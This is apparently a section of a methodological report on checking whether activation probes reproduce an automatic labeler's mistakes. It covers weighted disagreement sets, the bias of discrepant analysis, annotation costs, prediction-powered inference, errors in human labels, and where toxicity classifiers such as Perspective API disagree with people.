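Oversampling doesn't bias the final figures if the researcher knows each item's probability of selection. An item selected with probability π represents 1/π items in the pool, so it gets a weight of 1/π. Let *d* be 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise, and let *m* be 1 if the probe gives the human label and 0 otherwise. With sums over all annotated items, the estimates are

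q = Σ(d/π) / Σ(1/π)

s = Σ(dm/π) / Σ(d/π).

Suppose a pool has 100,000 comments, of which 10,000 score near the labeler's cutoff. The researcher annotates 384 of these and 720 of the rest:

| | Near the cutoff | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Comments in the pool | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Comments annotated | 384 | 720 |
| Weight of each | 26.04 | 125 |
| Disagreements found | 96 | 20 |
| Probe gives the human label | 48 | 2 |

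Without weights, the disagreement rate would be 116/1,104, or 10.5%, and the siding rate *s* would be 50/116, or 0.43. With weights, the 96 disagreements near the cutoff represent 2,500 comments in the pool and the 20 elsewhere represent another 2,500, so the disagreement rate is 5%. The probe matches the human label on an estimated 1,500 of these 5,000 comments (1,250 near the cutoff and 250 elsewhere), so *s* is 0.30.

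Oversampling near the cutoff reduces the number of comments to annotate by roughly 40%, less than the 25% disagreement rate there might suggest. The two-part sample of 1,104 comments gives an estimate of 0.30 with a margin of about 9.5 points, and a random sample would need about 1,800 comments to match that margin. Most of the margin comes from the 20 disagreements found elsewhere, which carry half the total weight. Annotating only the 384 comments near the cutoff would give an estimate of 0.50, which is correct for that group but far too high for the pool. Weighting cannot correct this, because comments elsewhere would have no chance of selection.

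The same principle is useful when automatic labels feed into a statistical model. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes design-based supervised learning, which corrects regressions on machine-labeled text using human labels for texts sampled with known probabilities.

### Why checking only the conflicts is misleading

Annotators need to check items on which the probe and the labeler agree, as well as those on which they conflict. A probe that copies the labeler will agree with it even on items where humans disagree with the labeler. Checking only the conflicts would save money but miss these items.

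Take 10,000 items and probe A from the earlier table of four imaginary probes (q = 0.05, a = 0.96 and s = 0.10):

| | Items | Do annotators see them? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe and labeler both right | 9,120 | No |
| Labeler right, probe wrong | 380 | Yes |
| Probe right, labeler wrong | 50 | Yes |
| Probe and labeler both wrong | 450 | No |

The annotators check 430 items and find 380 probe errors. If the researcher assumes the probe is right on the other 9,570 items, its accuracy appears to be 96.2% (9,620 items). But those unchecked items include 450 shared errors, so its actual accuracy is 91.7% (9,170 items).

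The estimate of the siding rate is even worse. With two labels, if the probe and labeler conflict and the labeler is wrong, the probe must be right. The annotators therefore find only labeler mistakes that the probe avoided, and the apparent siding rate is 50 out of 50, even for a probe that repeats 90% of its labeler's mistakes.

Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. The FDA guidance gives an example with 220 patients in which a new test agrees with an older, imperfect one on 95.9% of patients. A definitive test shows that the new test was right in eight of the nine conflicts, and correcting the older test's results for those eight patients raises the agreement to 99.5%. The new test now seems to detect 45 of 46 people with the condition (97.8%), but it really detects 44 of 51 (86.3%), because both tests were wrong about seven other patients, six of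 whom had the condition. The FDA notes that this kind of revision can only raise the apparent agreement, and that even a coin flip in place of the definitive test would raise it.

*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, also notes that the method gives biased estimates and that statisticians typically advise against it. Researchers still use it because it is cheap. *A 30-Min Nucleic Acid Amplification Point-of-Care Test for Genital Chlamydia trachomatis Infection* cites limited time and money as the reason. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* is more careful. Its researchers had a separate laboratory retest the conflicting results blind but left the main agreement figures unchanged.

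The conflicts in a random sample show the difference in accuracy between the probe and the labeler, because shared errors lower both accuracies equally. In the example above, the labeler is right on 330 more items than the probe, so its accuracy is 3.3 points higher (95% against 91.7%). The conflicts alone can't show the accuracy of either one.

The FDA's remedy is to check all the conflicts and a random sample of the agreements, then adjust the estimates. If annotators also label 957 of the 9,570 items on which the probe and labeler agree, they should find about 45 shared errors. Each represents ten items, which gives an estimate of 450 shared errors and a siding rate of 50/(50 + 450) = 0.10. With sampling error, the estimate would usually fall between 0.08 and 0.13. This method takes 1,387 labeled items and works well for a single probe. A second probe would conflict with the labeler on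 different items, so testing it equally well would require more labels.

The same bias can come from how researchers assign annotators. If a second person labels an item only when the first person disagrees with the labeler, nobody catches the mistakes that the first person and the labeler share.

### What the labels cost

Kumar and colleagues paid crowd workers in the United States $1 to rate 20 comments, or 5 cents per rating. The median time was 13 minutes, including questions about the workers themselves, so each rating took at most about 39 seconds. That pay comes to about $4.60 an hour, so a researcher who wants to pay fairly should expect to spend more. At $15 an hour, a 39-second rating costs 16 cents.

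The price of labeling factual answers depends on whether annotators are given the correct answer. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) reports that three students made 10,800 judgments on whether a model's answer matched a reference answer. Each student received a $75 gift card for about six hours of work, or about 2 cents and 6 seconds per judgment.

Checking a claim without a reference answer takes much longer, because the annotator has to search for evidence. Obeso and colleagues said they checked only 50 entities by hand because of the time it took. If each check took five minutes and the annotator earned $15 an hour, a check would cost $1.25.

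With three annotators per item, the costs are:

| | Random sample (1,920 items) | Group with 25% disagreement (384 items) | Both groups in the weighting example (1,104 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 5,760 | 1,152 | 3,312 |
| Toxicity ratings at 5 cents | $288, 62 hours | $58, 12 hours | $166, 36 hours |
| Answers compared with a reference at 2.1 cents | $120, 10 hours | $24, 2 hours | $69, 6 hours |
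| Claims checked by web search at $1.25 (assumed) | $7,200, 480 hours | $1,440, 96 hours | $4,140, 276 hours |

The first and last columns both allow an estimate for the whole pool, with similar margins of error. The middle column applies only to the group with 25% disagreement. For toxicity, the random sample costs so little that oversampling may not be worth the extra complexity. For claims checked by web search, oversampling saves about $3,000.

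These figures leave out platform fees, training, the researcher's own time, and discarded ratings. Kumar and colleagues recruited 300 people for their pilot on the meaning of "toxic", but only 225 passed the attention checks. If a quarter of the ratings were unusable but still had to be paid for, the random sample for toxicity would cost $384 instead of $288.

Three annotators may also be too few. In another pilot, Kumar and colleagues had ten people rate each of 200 comments. After two ratings, 37% of comments had come within 10% of their final average, and after five ratings, 78% had. They chose five raters per comment. Using five here would raise the cost of the random sample to $480.

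### Combining many automatic labels with a few human ones

Automatic labels cost almost nothing, so researchers usually have far more of them than human labels. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses both by taking an estimate from the large automatic set and correcting it with the difference between human and automatic labels on a small set.

Suppose a researcher wants to know the probe's agreement with the concept. For each item, let *Z* be 1 if the probe matches the human label and 0 otherwise, and let *g* be 1 if it matches the labeler's label and 0 otherwise. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, give the general estimator, which here becomes

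λ × (average of g on the items without human labels) + average of (Z − λg) on the items with human labels,

where λ controls how much the automatic labels contribute. If λ is 0, the estimator uses only human labels. If λ is 1 and the probe matches the labeler on 95.7% of the large set, the researcher starts from 95.7% and adds the correction from the small set. For probe A, that correction is about −4 points, which gives the true figure of 91.7%.

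If the items with human labels are a random sample of the same pool, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, because the two terms containing λ cancel on average. The labeler's quality affects only the estimate's precision. Gao and colleagues show that the best choice of λ and a very large automatic set reduce the number of human labels needed by a fraction about equal to the square of the correlation between *Z* and *g*.

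For probe A, the squared correlation is 0.38. With 1,920 human labels, PPI would narrow the margin on the probe's accuracy from 1.2 points to 1.0, which would otherwise take about 3,100 labels. For the more accurate probe B, PPI reduces the number of human labels needed by only 11%, because the probe is often right when it disagrees with the labeler. For an exact copy of the labeler, *g* is always 1, so the automatic labels don't reduce the number needed at all.

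PPI helps much less with the siding rate, because computing it requires knowing which items the labeler got wrong, and the labeler's own verdicts don't show this. A separate predictor of the labeler's mistakes can help, such as a second labeler or the distance of the score from the cutoff. PPI can then estimate the share of items the labeler gets wrong and the share that the labeler gets wrong but the probe gets right. The siding rate *s* is the second share divided by the first. But mistakes are rare and hard to predict. The second labeler described earlier catches 40% of the mistakes, and half of the items it flags are mistakes. Its squared correlation with the actual mistakes is 0.18, so it would save about 18% of the human labels needed to estimate the labeler's error rate.

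With few human labels, PPI can do worse than human labels alone. The guarantee against this no longer strictly holds when the researcher has to estimate the best λ from the same small sample. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) warns that inaccurate predictions can make the results worse. The usual confidence intervals also assume that the estimate is roughly normally distributed, which may not be true in a small sample. Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test for small samples that avoids this assumption, though it requires symmetric data. Researchers can plan a study with the sample-size formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which give the same answer as the ordinary ones when the automatic labels carry no information.

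If the researcher has oversampled some items, the correction needs the same weights as any other estimate from that sample. Choosing new items based on earlier human labels is more complicated. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most uses of PPI in AI evaluation assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results, although newer versions relax this assumption. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for dividing a single budget between automatic predictors and human labels. It chooses which predictors to run on each item, then selects items for human labeling in proportion to the remaining uncertainty. For a disagreement set, this would direct expensive fact-checks toward claims that several cheap labelers leave uncertain, while the known selection probabilities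 keep the final estimate unbiased.

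## What if the human label is wrong?

A disagreement set includes the annotators' mistakes as well as the classifier's. Annotators who are wrong on 5% of all items can be wrong on half of the disputed ones, and each of those mistakes counts against a probe that gives the right answer. The formulas so far assume that the human label is always correct, so the siding rate needs a correction.

### Why disagreements concentrate human mistakes

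Suppose there are only two possible labels, and the classifier and a human annotator each mislabel 5% of 10,000 items, independently of each other. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The classifier alone is wrong on 0.05 × 0.95 × 10,000 = 475 items, and the annotator alone is wrong on another 475. Both are wrong on 25 items, where they agree because there is only one wrong label to choose. The annotator is therefore wrong on half of the 950 items where they disagree.

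Let e_H be the annotator's error rate and e_L the labeler's. If the errors are independent, the share of the disagreement set on which the human label is wrong is

h = e_H(1 − e_L) / [e_H(1 − e_L) + e_L(1 − e_H)].

The share of disagreements where the human label is wrong, h, is below one half only if the annotator makes fewer mistakes than the labeler. A more accurate labeler therefore makes the human labels in the disagreement set less reliable. If the labeler's error rate falls from 5% to 2% while the annotator's stays at 5%, h rises from 50% to 72%.

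Using several annotators helps a great deal if their mistakes are independent. A majority vote of three is wrong only when at least two annotators are wrong, which happens on 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7% of items. That lowers h to about 12%, and a majority vote of five lowers it to about 2%.

In existing datasets, h can be large. For *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had an ensemble of four language models relabel 160 items from each of four datasets on factual consistency. Two of the researchers then judged every item on which the ensemble and the dataset disagreed, without seeing either label. The counts below follow from the percentages they report:

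| Dataset | Disagreements | Dataset's label wrong | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 63 | 27 | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 55 | 34 | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact verification) | 28 | 13 | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 36 | 10 | 28% |

When the ensemble was more than 95% confident, over two thirds of the human labels it contradicted were wrong. A researcher who looks for a labeler's most confident mistakes may therefore collect mostly human mistakes. The ensemble included GPT-4 and two small open models, and a more accurate labeler would probably raise h on the same datasets.

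### A good probe can look undecided

From here on, let *s* be the share of the labeler's real mistakes on which the probe gives the correct label, and let s_obs be the share of the whole disagreement set on which it gives the human label. Where the human is right, the probe matches the human label at rate *s*. Where the human is wrong, the labeler is right, and the probe matches the human label only when it makes a mistake of its own, at rate 1 − a. So

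s_obs = (1 − h)s + h(1 − a).

With h = 0.5, s = 0.9 and a = 0.96, the observed rate is 0.45 + 0.02 = 0.47. The probe avoids nine tenths of the labeler's mistakes but seems to lean neither way. The table compares it with the four imaginary probes from earlier:

| Probe | a | s | s_obs at h = 0.12 | s_obs at h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right about the concept | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Good probe | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
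| B | 0.986 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| A | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Exact copy of the labeler | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Errors in the human labels lower the observed rate most for the best probes and hardly change it for probes that copy the classifier. A high rate is therefore fairly safe evidence against copying, unless the probe shares the annotators' mistakes. A middling rate could come from a mediocre probe or from poor human labels. AUROC has the same weakness, since even a flawless probe would score about 0.5 on a set where half of the human labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the two labels.

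### Correcting the siding rate

Solving for *s* gives

s = [s_obs − h(1 − a)] / (1 − h).

The corrected rate, s, is sensitive to h. For an observed rate of 0.47 and a = 0.96, s is 0.76 if h is 0.40, 0.90 if h is 0.50 and almost 1 if h is 0.55. Since s cannot exceed 1, h can be at most (1 − s_obs)/a, which is about 0.55 here.

One way to estimate h is to have better-qualified people re-judge a random sample of the disputed items. A precise estimate takes more than 50 items. If 25 of 50 human labels turn out to be wrong, the 95% confidence interval for h runs from 0.37 to 0.63, and the corrected rate could be anywhere from 0.72 to 1.

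A disagreement set often has only a hundred or so items, so it is usually better to re-judge them all. With only two possible labels, correcting an annotator's mistake makes the human label match the classifier's, so the item drops out of the set. The researcher can then compute *s* directly from the remaining items, without the formula. But the set is now smaller, so if h is 0.5, a researcher who wants 96 real labeler mistakes has to start with about 192 disagreements.

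Another way is to estimate the annotators' error rate from how often they disagree. If two annotators each mislabel a fraction e of items, and their errors are independent, they disagree on 2e(1 − e) of items, so a disagreement rate of 9.5% implies that each is wrong on 5%. Statistical models can do this for many annotators at once. The Dawid–Skene model estimates the true labels and each annotator's reliability together, and the later GLAD model also estimates each item's difficulty (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026, *From Ground Truth to Measurement*).

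Medical researchers have similar formulas for tests judged against an imperfect standard. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* lists seven, most of which need the standard's error rates. One gives upper and lower bounds instead of a single value. Bounds would suit a siding rate too, because reporting "between 0.76 and 0.90, for h between 0.4 and 0.5" is more honest than reporting a single corrected figure that depends on a guess.

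### When people and the labeler find the same items hard

Annotators' mistakes are not really independent, because some items are hard for everyone. Chew and colleagues studied 500 sentence pairs for which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from the other. The odds of a wrong label were about nine times higher for ambiguous pairs. The researchers identified those pairs partly from the annotations, which probably inflates the figure. Sentence length and word overlap explained almost nothing about which labels were wrong.

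Suppose that 10% of items are ambiguous, and that each annotator mislabels 32% of those but only 2% of the rest. The average is still 5%. Suppose also that the labeler has the same two error rates. For 10,000 items and a majority of three annotators, the outcome changes as follows:

| | Errors equally likely on every item | Errors concentrated on ambiguous items |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler wrong, majority right | 496 | 422 |
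| Majority wrong, labeler right | 69 | 175 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 78 |
| h | 12% | 29% |

The majority vote helps less because annotators are often wrong about the same item. The majority and the labeler share a mistake on 78 items. These items are not in the disagreement set, so the siding rate leaves out almost a sixth of the labeler's mistakes.

Correlated errors also make the correction inaccurate. In this example, two annotators disagree on 7.9% of items. A researcher who assumes their errors are independent would infer that each annotator is wrong on 4.1% of items, that the majority vote is wrong on 0.5%, and that h is about 8%. The formula would then correct the good probe's observed rate from 0.65 to only 0.70, although the true value is 0.90.

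The formula can also overestimate *s*. The researcher measures *a* on items where the annotators and the labeler agree, and most of those are easy. A probe that is right on 96% of them may be right on only 70% of the items the annotators got wrong. If its true *s* is 0.7 and *h* is 0.5, its observed rate is 0.50, and the formula with *a* = 0.96 estimates *s* as 0.96, because it counts most of the annotators' mistakes that the probe repeats as correct answers. Replacing *a* with the probe's accuracy on equally hard agreement items reduces this error.

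Requiring all three annotators to agree lowers h from 29% to 8%, but it keeps only 270 of the 422 labeler mistakes and only 101 of the 243 on ambiguous items. The siding rate would then mainly describe the easy cases.

Language models do seem to have difficulty with the same texts as people. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) all labeled the same 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 language models apply the same instructions. They then compared the models' labels with each researcher's in turn. In the seven studies on which the researchers agreed most, the models matched the researcher being compared on 89% of the texts where the other two agreed and 66% of the texts where they differed.

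Nakamura and colleagues conclude that human labels should not automatically take precedence. They also found that 165 crowd workers agreed with the researchers less than recent models did, so crowd labels may be a poor way to correct a strong labeler. The researchers had no training or practice round, though, and a trained team would probably have agreed more often. For one study, clearer coding rules also raised the researchers' chance-corrected agreement from about 0.27 to 0.64, although the researchers were relabeling texts they had already seen.

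### Who wins when people look again?

Adjudication, a further human review of conflicting labels, is the obvious way to find out which label is wrong, but the result can depend on what the adjudicators see.

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) compares the hallucination labels in two datasets, QAGS-C and SummEval, with verdicts from GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hallucination here means content in a summary that its source article doesn't support. Two adjudicators independently re-judged all 41 conflicts in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval, agreeing with each other on 87.8% and 83% of these items, respectively.

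When the two models agreed with each other but not with the dataset, the adjudicators sided with the models on 71% of items for QAGS-C (15 of 21) and 87% for SummEval (55 of 63). If those verdicts are right, most of the apparent labeler mistakes in such a disagreement set are human mistakes, and a flawless probe would match the dataset's label on only 13% of the SummEval conflicts.

The design makes those figures hard to trust. The adjudicators, who both wrote the paper, saw the dataset's label, each model's written reasons, and the exact words that a model considered unsupported. They therefore had evidence to approve for a "hallucinated" verdict but nothing comparable for a "consistent" one. They accepted 43 of the 44 joint "hallucinated" verdicts but only 27 of the 40 joint "consistent" ones. They also had no shared written definition of hallucination and relied on their own ideas of it.

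The tie-breaking rule also favored the models. If the two adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, the final label was decided by a majority vote among the dataset's label, the two models' labels and the adjudicators' own two. The adjudicators' labels cancelled out, so the models' label would win three to two whenever both models differed from the dataset. This could have affected at most 5 items in QAGS-C and 17 in SummEval, because the adjudicators had agreed on the others from the start.

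Some of the overturned labels may not reflect a mistake by any annotator. The version of SummEval in this study counts a summary as consistent only if all three experts gave it the top score of 5, so a single 4 makes the label "hallucinated".

### What seeing the model's answer does

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how a model's suggestions affect annotators' labels, in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowd workers. Five workers assigned themes to each quote from a set of community conversations. Without suggestions, the majority's labels overlapped 40% with GPT-4's. When workers saw GPT-4's labels first, the overlap rose to 81–87%, depending on how the interface presented them.

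GPT-4's answers had an average F1 (a measure that combines missed labels and false alarms) of 0.47 against the unassisted labels. The same answers had an average F1 of 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

Seeing the same suggestions also makes annotators agree more, so the high agreement between Atasoy and colleagues' adjudicators is weak evidence that they were right. The effect may be smaller for experts, or for questions with a clearer answer. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found only a weak tendency to overlook errors in a task it calls objective. Its participants who were more skeptical of AI corrected more labels and were more accurate overall.

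Researchers can still learn from the labeler when annotators are blinded. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators recorded their judgments before they saw the model's. For a disagreement set, researchers could keep the first judgment as the human label and use a second, informed judgment to find out why the two differed. If the annotator changes the label after seeing a fact they had missed, an adjudicator who doesn't know where the fact came from can check it.

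### A blinded review

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, describe a better-protected review. They compared GPT-6 with JEV, a cheap model that returns only a verdict and probabilities, on three benchmarks. A member of the team judged 183 items without seeing the benchmark's label or either model's verdict, and could answer "cannot determine". On 55 of these items, both models had contradicted the label:

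| Benchmark | Items | Reviewers sided with the models | Reviewers sided with the label | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (is an answer supported by the evidence?) | 26 | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| RewardBench (which response is better?) | 14 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| JudgeBench (which response is correct, on hard problems?) | 15 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

So h can be very high even with blinding, but it varies too much between tasks for a figure from one dataset to be used to correct a siding rate on another. JudgeBench also shows that most items in the set may fit neither "human wrong" nor "labeler wrong". Of the 24 items on which GPT-6 contradicted the label, whether or not JEV did too, the reviewers confirmed the label on 5, sided with GPT-6 on 2 and reached no decision on 17.

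On 240 HaluEval answers, correcting the labels changed which model scored higher. JEV scored 87.5% and GPT-6 86.7% under the original labels, but after the correction GPT-6 scored 98.3% and JEV 95.8%. Label errors could also reverse a comparison between two probes.

The review has its own weaknesses. The plan called for a second human reviewer, but the team used another language model instead. Li and colleagues themselves warn that a language model may share blind spots with the models under review. An author who had seen the overall results settled the 39 items on which the two reviews differed.

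### Mistakes on items where everyone agrees

Atasoy and colleagues kept the original label for every summary on which the dataset and both models agreed. This doesn't affect h, which concerns only disputed items. But in any accuracy computed from the corrected labels, mistakes shared by the dataset and both models still count as correct. The medical studies that recheck only conflicting results have the same problem.

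Such mistakes can be common. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) reviewed 530 answers by AI tutors on which two language-model judges had disagreed, and 100 on which they had agreed. The reviewers overturned 10 of the 100 agreed verdicts, all of which had passed an answer that the reviewers considered sycophantic. Li and colleagues' reviewers also checked 20 items that nobody disputed, confirming 18 and remaining undecided on the other two. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) rechecked only the disputed items and found many annotator errors, but acknowledges that annotators may also have been wrong where the models agreed with them.

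### Dropping the ambiguous items first

Researchers can also make a labeler look reliable by removing difficult items before comparing it with people. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate conversations from 1 (extremely low stakes) to 10 (extremely high stakes) and state its confidence. They discarded conversations that scored from 4 to 7 or had low confidence. The study's main contributors then rated samples of the rest, with two raters per conversation. The raters agreed with GPT-4o's label on 86.7% of items, but with each other on only 77.6%. The gap was widest for Aya Redteaming, a set of harmful prompts that often depend on cultural knowledge, where they agreed with GPT-4o on 75% of items and with each other on 58%.

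McKenzie and colleagues take this as support for GPT-4o's labels, and the formulas above seem to support them even more strongly. If the raters' errors were independent, their 77.6% agreement would mean that each was wrong on about 13% of items. A labeler that is never wrong would match such a rater about 87% of the time, which is almost exactly the rate they found for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's implied error rate is below 1%, and h is about 96%.

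But the filter undermines this reasoning, because it kept only conversations that GPT-4o rated as clear enough, which probably removed many whose GPT-4o labels people would have disputed. In the earlier pool of 100,000 comments, dropping the 10,000 near the labeler's cutoff would remove half of all disagreements and lower the disagreement rate from 5% to 2.8%. The samples were also small, with margins of error of about 9 points for the 86.7% figure and 14 for the 77.6% figure, so it is uncertain which is truly higher.

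The agreement figures therefore apply only to conversations that GPT-4o classified as clear, but a probe in use also has to judge unclear ones. A disagreement set drawn from the filtered data would be small, probably consist largely of rater mistakes, and leave out the borderline cases where a probe is most likely to pick up GPT-4o's own interpretation. Drawing the set before applying any filter and reporting results for ambiguous items separately would avoid this.

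### When may a human label overrule the labeler?

A human label deserves to overrule the labeler only if the human is more likely to be right about that kind of item. With independent errors and two labels, this means a lower error rate than the labeler's. In practice, four conditions make it plausible:

- The annotators and the labeler answered the same question, under written rules that cover borderline cases.
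- The annotators recorded their labels before seeing any verdict, score or explanation from the labeler or the probe.
- They had the knowledge or evidence that the question requires. Researchers can check this by mixing in items with known answers that are about as hard as the disputed ones. For medical claims, *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) uses two kinds of adjudication, one by medical experts and one that checks the text against published sources.
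- Several annotators gave the same label independently, or a blinded adjudicator confirmed it and was free to answer "cannot determine". High agreement on the whole dataset is not enough, because the disputed items are usually harder.

An item that fails these conditions should not count as a labeler mistake. The researcher can leave such items out of the main siding rate, then report how far the rate would move if the human label were correct on all of them, or if the labeler's were. Suppose 60 of 100 disputed items meet the conditions and the probe gives the human label on 48 of them, a siding rate of 0.80. Suppose it also gives the human label on 20 of the other 40. If the human label is correct on all 40, the rate is 68/100, or 0.68. If the labeler's label is correct on all 40, none of them are labeler mistakes, and the rate stays at 0.80. Some of those 40 items may have no single correct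 label, because people can disagree about toxicity without anyone being wrong.

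## Where do toxicity classifiers and people differ, and whose judgement counts?

Toxicity classifiers tend to flag friendly swearing and harmless mentions of identity groups, and to miss hostility that contains no rude words. People also disagree with each other about toxicity, often because their experiences or beliefs differ rather than because someone made a mistake. Most readers may think the classifier mislabeled a comment, while the people the comment is about agree with the label. Researchers therefore have to decide whose judgment defines toxicity before they build a disagreement set.

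### What a Perspective score means

Perspective API gives each comment a score from 0 to 1. According to Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted by a GitHub user, a score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. The score estimates how many readers would object, not how strongly, so a comment at 0.7 isn't necessarily worse than one at 0.5. The Civil Comments data, which Jigsaw released for training such classifiers, also records the share of raters who found a comment toxic. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* explains that three to ten people rated each comment, and that if 7 of 10 called it toxic, a model might learn to predict 70%.

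Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, dispute this reading. They point out that Jigsaw normalized the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic, while most real comments are harmless. For example, if 0.7 is the correct probability for a comment in the balanced dataset, the odds that it is toxic are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33 to 1. In a forum where only 10% of comments are toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds for the same comment fall to 0.26 to 1, a probability of 21%.

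Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity also differs from the instructions for its annotators. The definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave the discussion, but Hartmann and colleagues found that the instructions required only one of the two. A rude joke that nobody would leave over is therefore toxic under the instructions but not under the definition. Annotators who work from the definition will disagree with Perspective about such jokes even if it predicts its own raters' labels perfectly.

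### Perspective's errors, 2021 to 2023

Kumar and colleagues compared Perspective with 17,280 crowd workers, who rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The correlation between the ratings and Perspective's scores was only 0.39, though a random sample might give a different figure because the researchers oversampled contested comments. Even among comments that Perspective scored at 0.9 or more, the median rating reached "moderately toxic" for only about half. The raters would agree with Perspective more often if "slightly toxic" counted as toxic.

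The researchers then examined 200 of the comments with the largest gaps, 100 in each direction. Where Perspective scored higher than the raters, the usual reason was swearing. Of those 100 comments, 82 contained profanity that the raters didn't find toxic, such as "holy shit, you are perfect!", which scored 0.83. The comments that Perspective scored too low were more varied. Identity attacks on minorities, women and LGBTQ+ people made up 39 of them, political messages 17, adult content 11, and threats of violence or rape 9. Small changes in spelling also changed the score. A swear word run together with the words around it scored 0.21, and 0.93 after the researchers added spaces.

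A probe that reproduced these errors would flag friendly swearing and miss many identity attacks, so a disagreement set for Perspective needs both kinds of comment. But the counts come from the most extreme errors, and the mix may be different among ordinary ones.

The mix also depends on who or what wrote the text. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) reduced a language model's toxicity in several ways, such as filtering its training text with Perspective and rejecting outputs that another classifier flagged. After the strongest interventions, most of the outputs that Perspective scored above 0.75 were false positives, according to human raters. Many of these false positives mentioned identity groups. For the model with the most heavily filtered training text, 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

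This can happen even if the classifier is no worse than before. Suppose that 5% of a model's outputs are toxic, and that a classifier flags 80% of the toxic outputs and 1% of the harmless ones. About 19% of its flags are then false. If training removes 95% of the toxic outputs, only 0.25% of what remains is toxic, and 83% of the flags are false. The study is old, but the arithmetic applies to any classifier and any model that rarely produces toxic text. The high-scoring outputs of such a model are an easy source of false positives for a disagreement set, but its outputs will include few false negatives.

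Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, tested Perspective on SASS, a benchmark of 250 sentences that they wrote to expose Perspective's weaknesses. Perspective had an F1 score of 0.08 and caught only 5% of the toxic sentences. These scores are low largely because the researchers checked many of the toxic sentences against Perspective as they wrote them and kept those that scored below 0.5. On 1,000 tweets from an existing hate-speech benchmark, Perspective's F1 score was 0.48.

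The human labels in SASS are also unusual because they average the three researchers' own ratings. The researchers expected "You shouldn't think that way", an example of gaslighting, to score high. They suspect that most ordinary raters would call many of their sentences harmless, and they argue that majority voting hides harm that only a minority notices. If most raters would call those sentences harmless, Perspective's low scores agree with the majority, and a disagreement set based on majority vote would leave the sentences out.

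### Newer classifiers and language-model judges

Other classifiers make different errors from Perspective. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares four harm classifiers, including Perspective, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Most pairs had a kappa below 0.20. Perspective's kappa was 0.33 with a RoBERTa-based classifier on one benchmark and 0.002 with another classifier on a different benchmark. Some of this disagreement probably reflects different definitions of harm, and kappa is also low when one classifier flags far more items than the other. Still, items that one classifier mislabels are unlikely to work as a set of another classifier's mistakes.

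Language-model judges may flag too much. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, the judge labeled 748 texts hateful that people had labeled non-hateful, and made the opposite error on 270. In a check of 900 texts, the counts were 58 and 19. The judge's F1 score was about 0.75 for texts about Asian people and 0.76 for texts about Black people, against 0.96 for texts about Christians. These gaps are a good reason to report a probe's siding rate separately for each group, but they don't prove that the judge is worse at classifying some groups' texts, because F1 depends partly on how common hateful texts are in each group. The check also found no disagreements over texts by two recent models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS-20b, so a pool of recent models' output may contain very few disputed items.

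Several judges can miss the same toxic text. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) compares the verdicts of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 with expert-adjudicated toxicity labels. GPT-4 was right on 82% of items, close to the 84% to 86% that three human annotators each achieved. But 14.2% of the toxic items were missed by all three models. GPT-4 caught 80% of the toxic items, and the three models caught 60% on average, so if their misses had been independent, all three would have missed the same item at most 5% of the time. These models are old, and newer ones may miss less. But a researcher who used one of the three to check another would not have found any of the misses they shared.

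### Probes trained on human labels and on a classifier's labels

Some toxicity probes aren't trained on an automatic classifier's labels. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained a linear probe on the last layer of GPT-2 medium, a small, old language model. They used 561,808 comments that Jigsaw had labeled with the help of human raters, and held out a tenth for validation. The probe classified 94% of the held-out comments correctly, which may be less impressive than it sounds, because a probe that never flags anything would score 90% if 90% of the comments were harmless. The words that best match the probe's direction are mostly obscenities, so it could well flag friendly swearing too, though Perspective's labels wouldn't be the cause.

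Wehner and Fritz, by contrast, took every training label from a RoBERTa classifier. The two probes need different disagreement sets:

| | Lee and colleagues | Wehner and Fritz |
|---|---|---|
| Text the probe reads | Online comments | A language model's replies to toxic comments |
| Source of the labels | Human raters | RoBERTa toxicity classifier |
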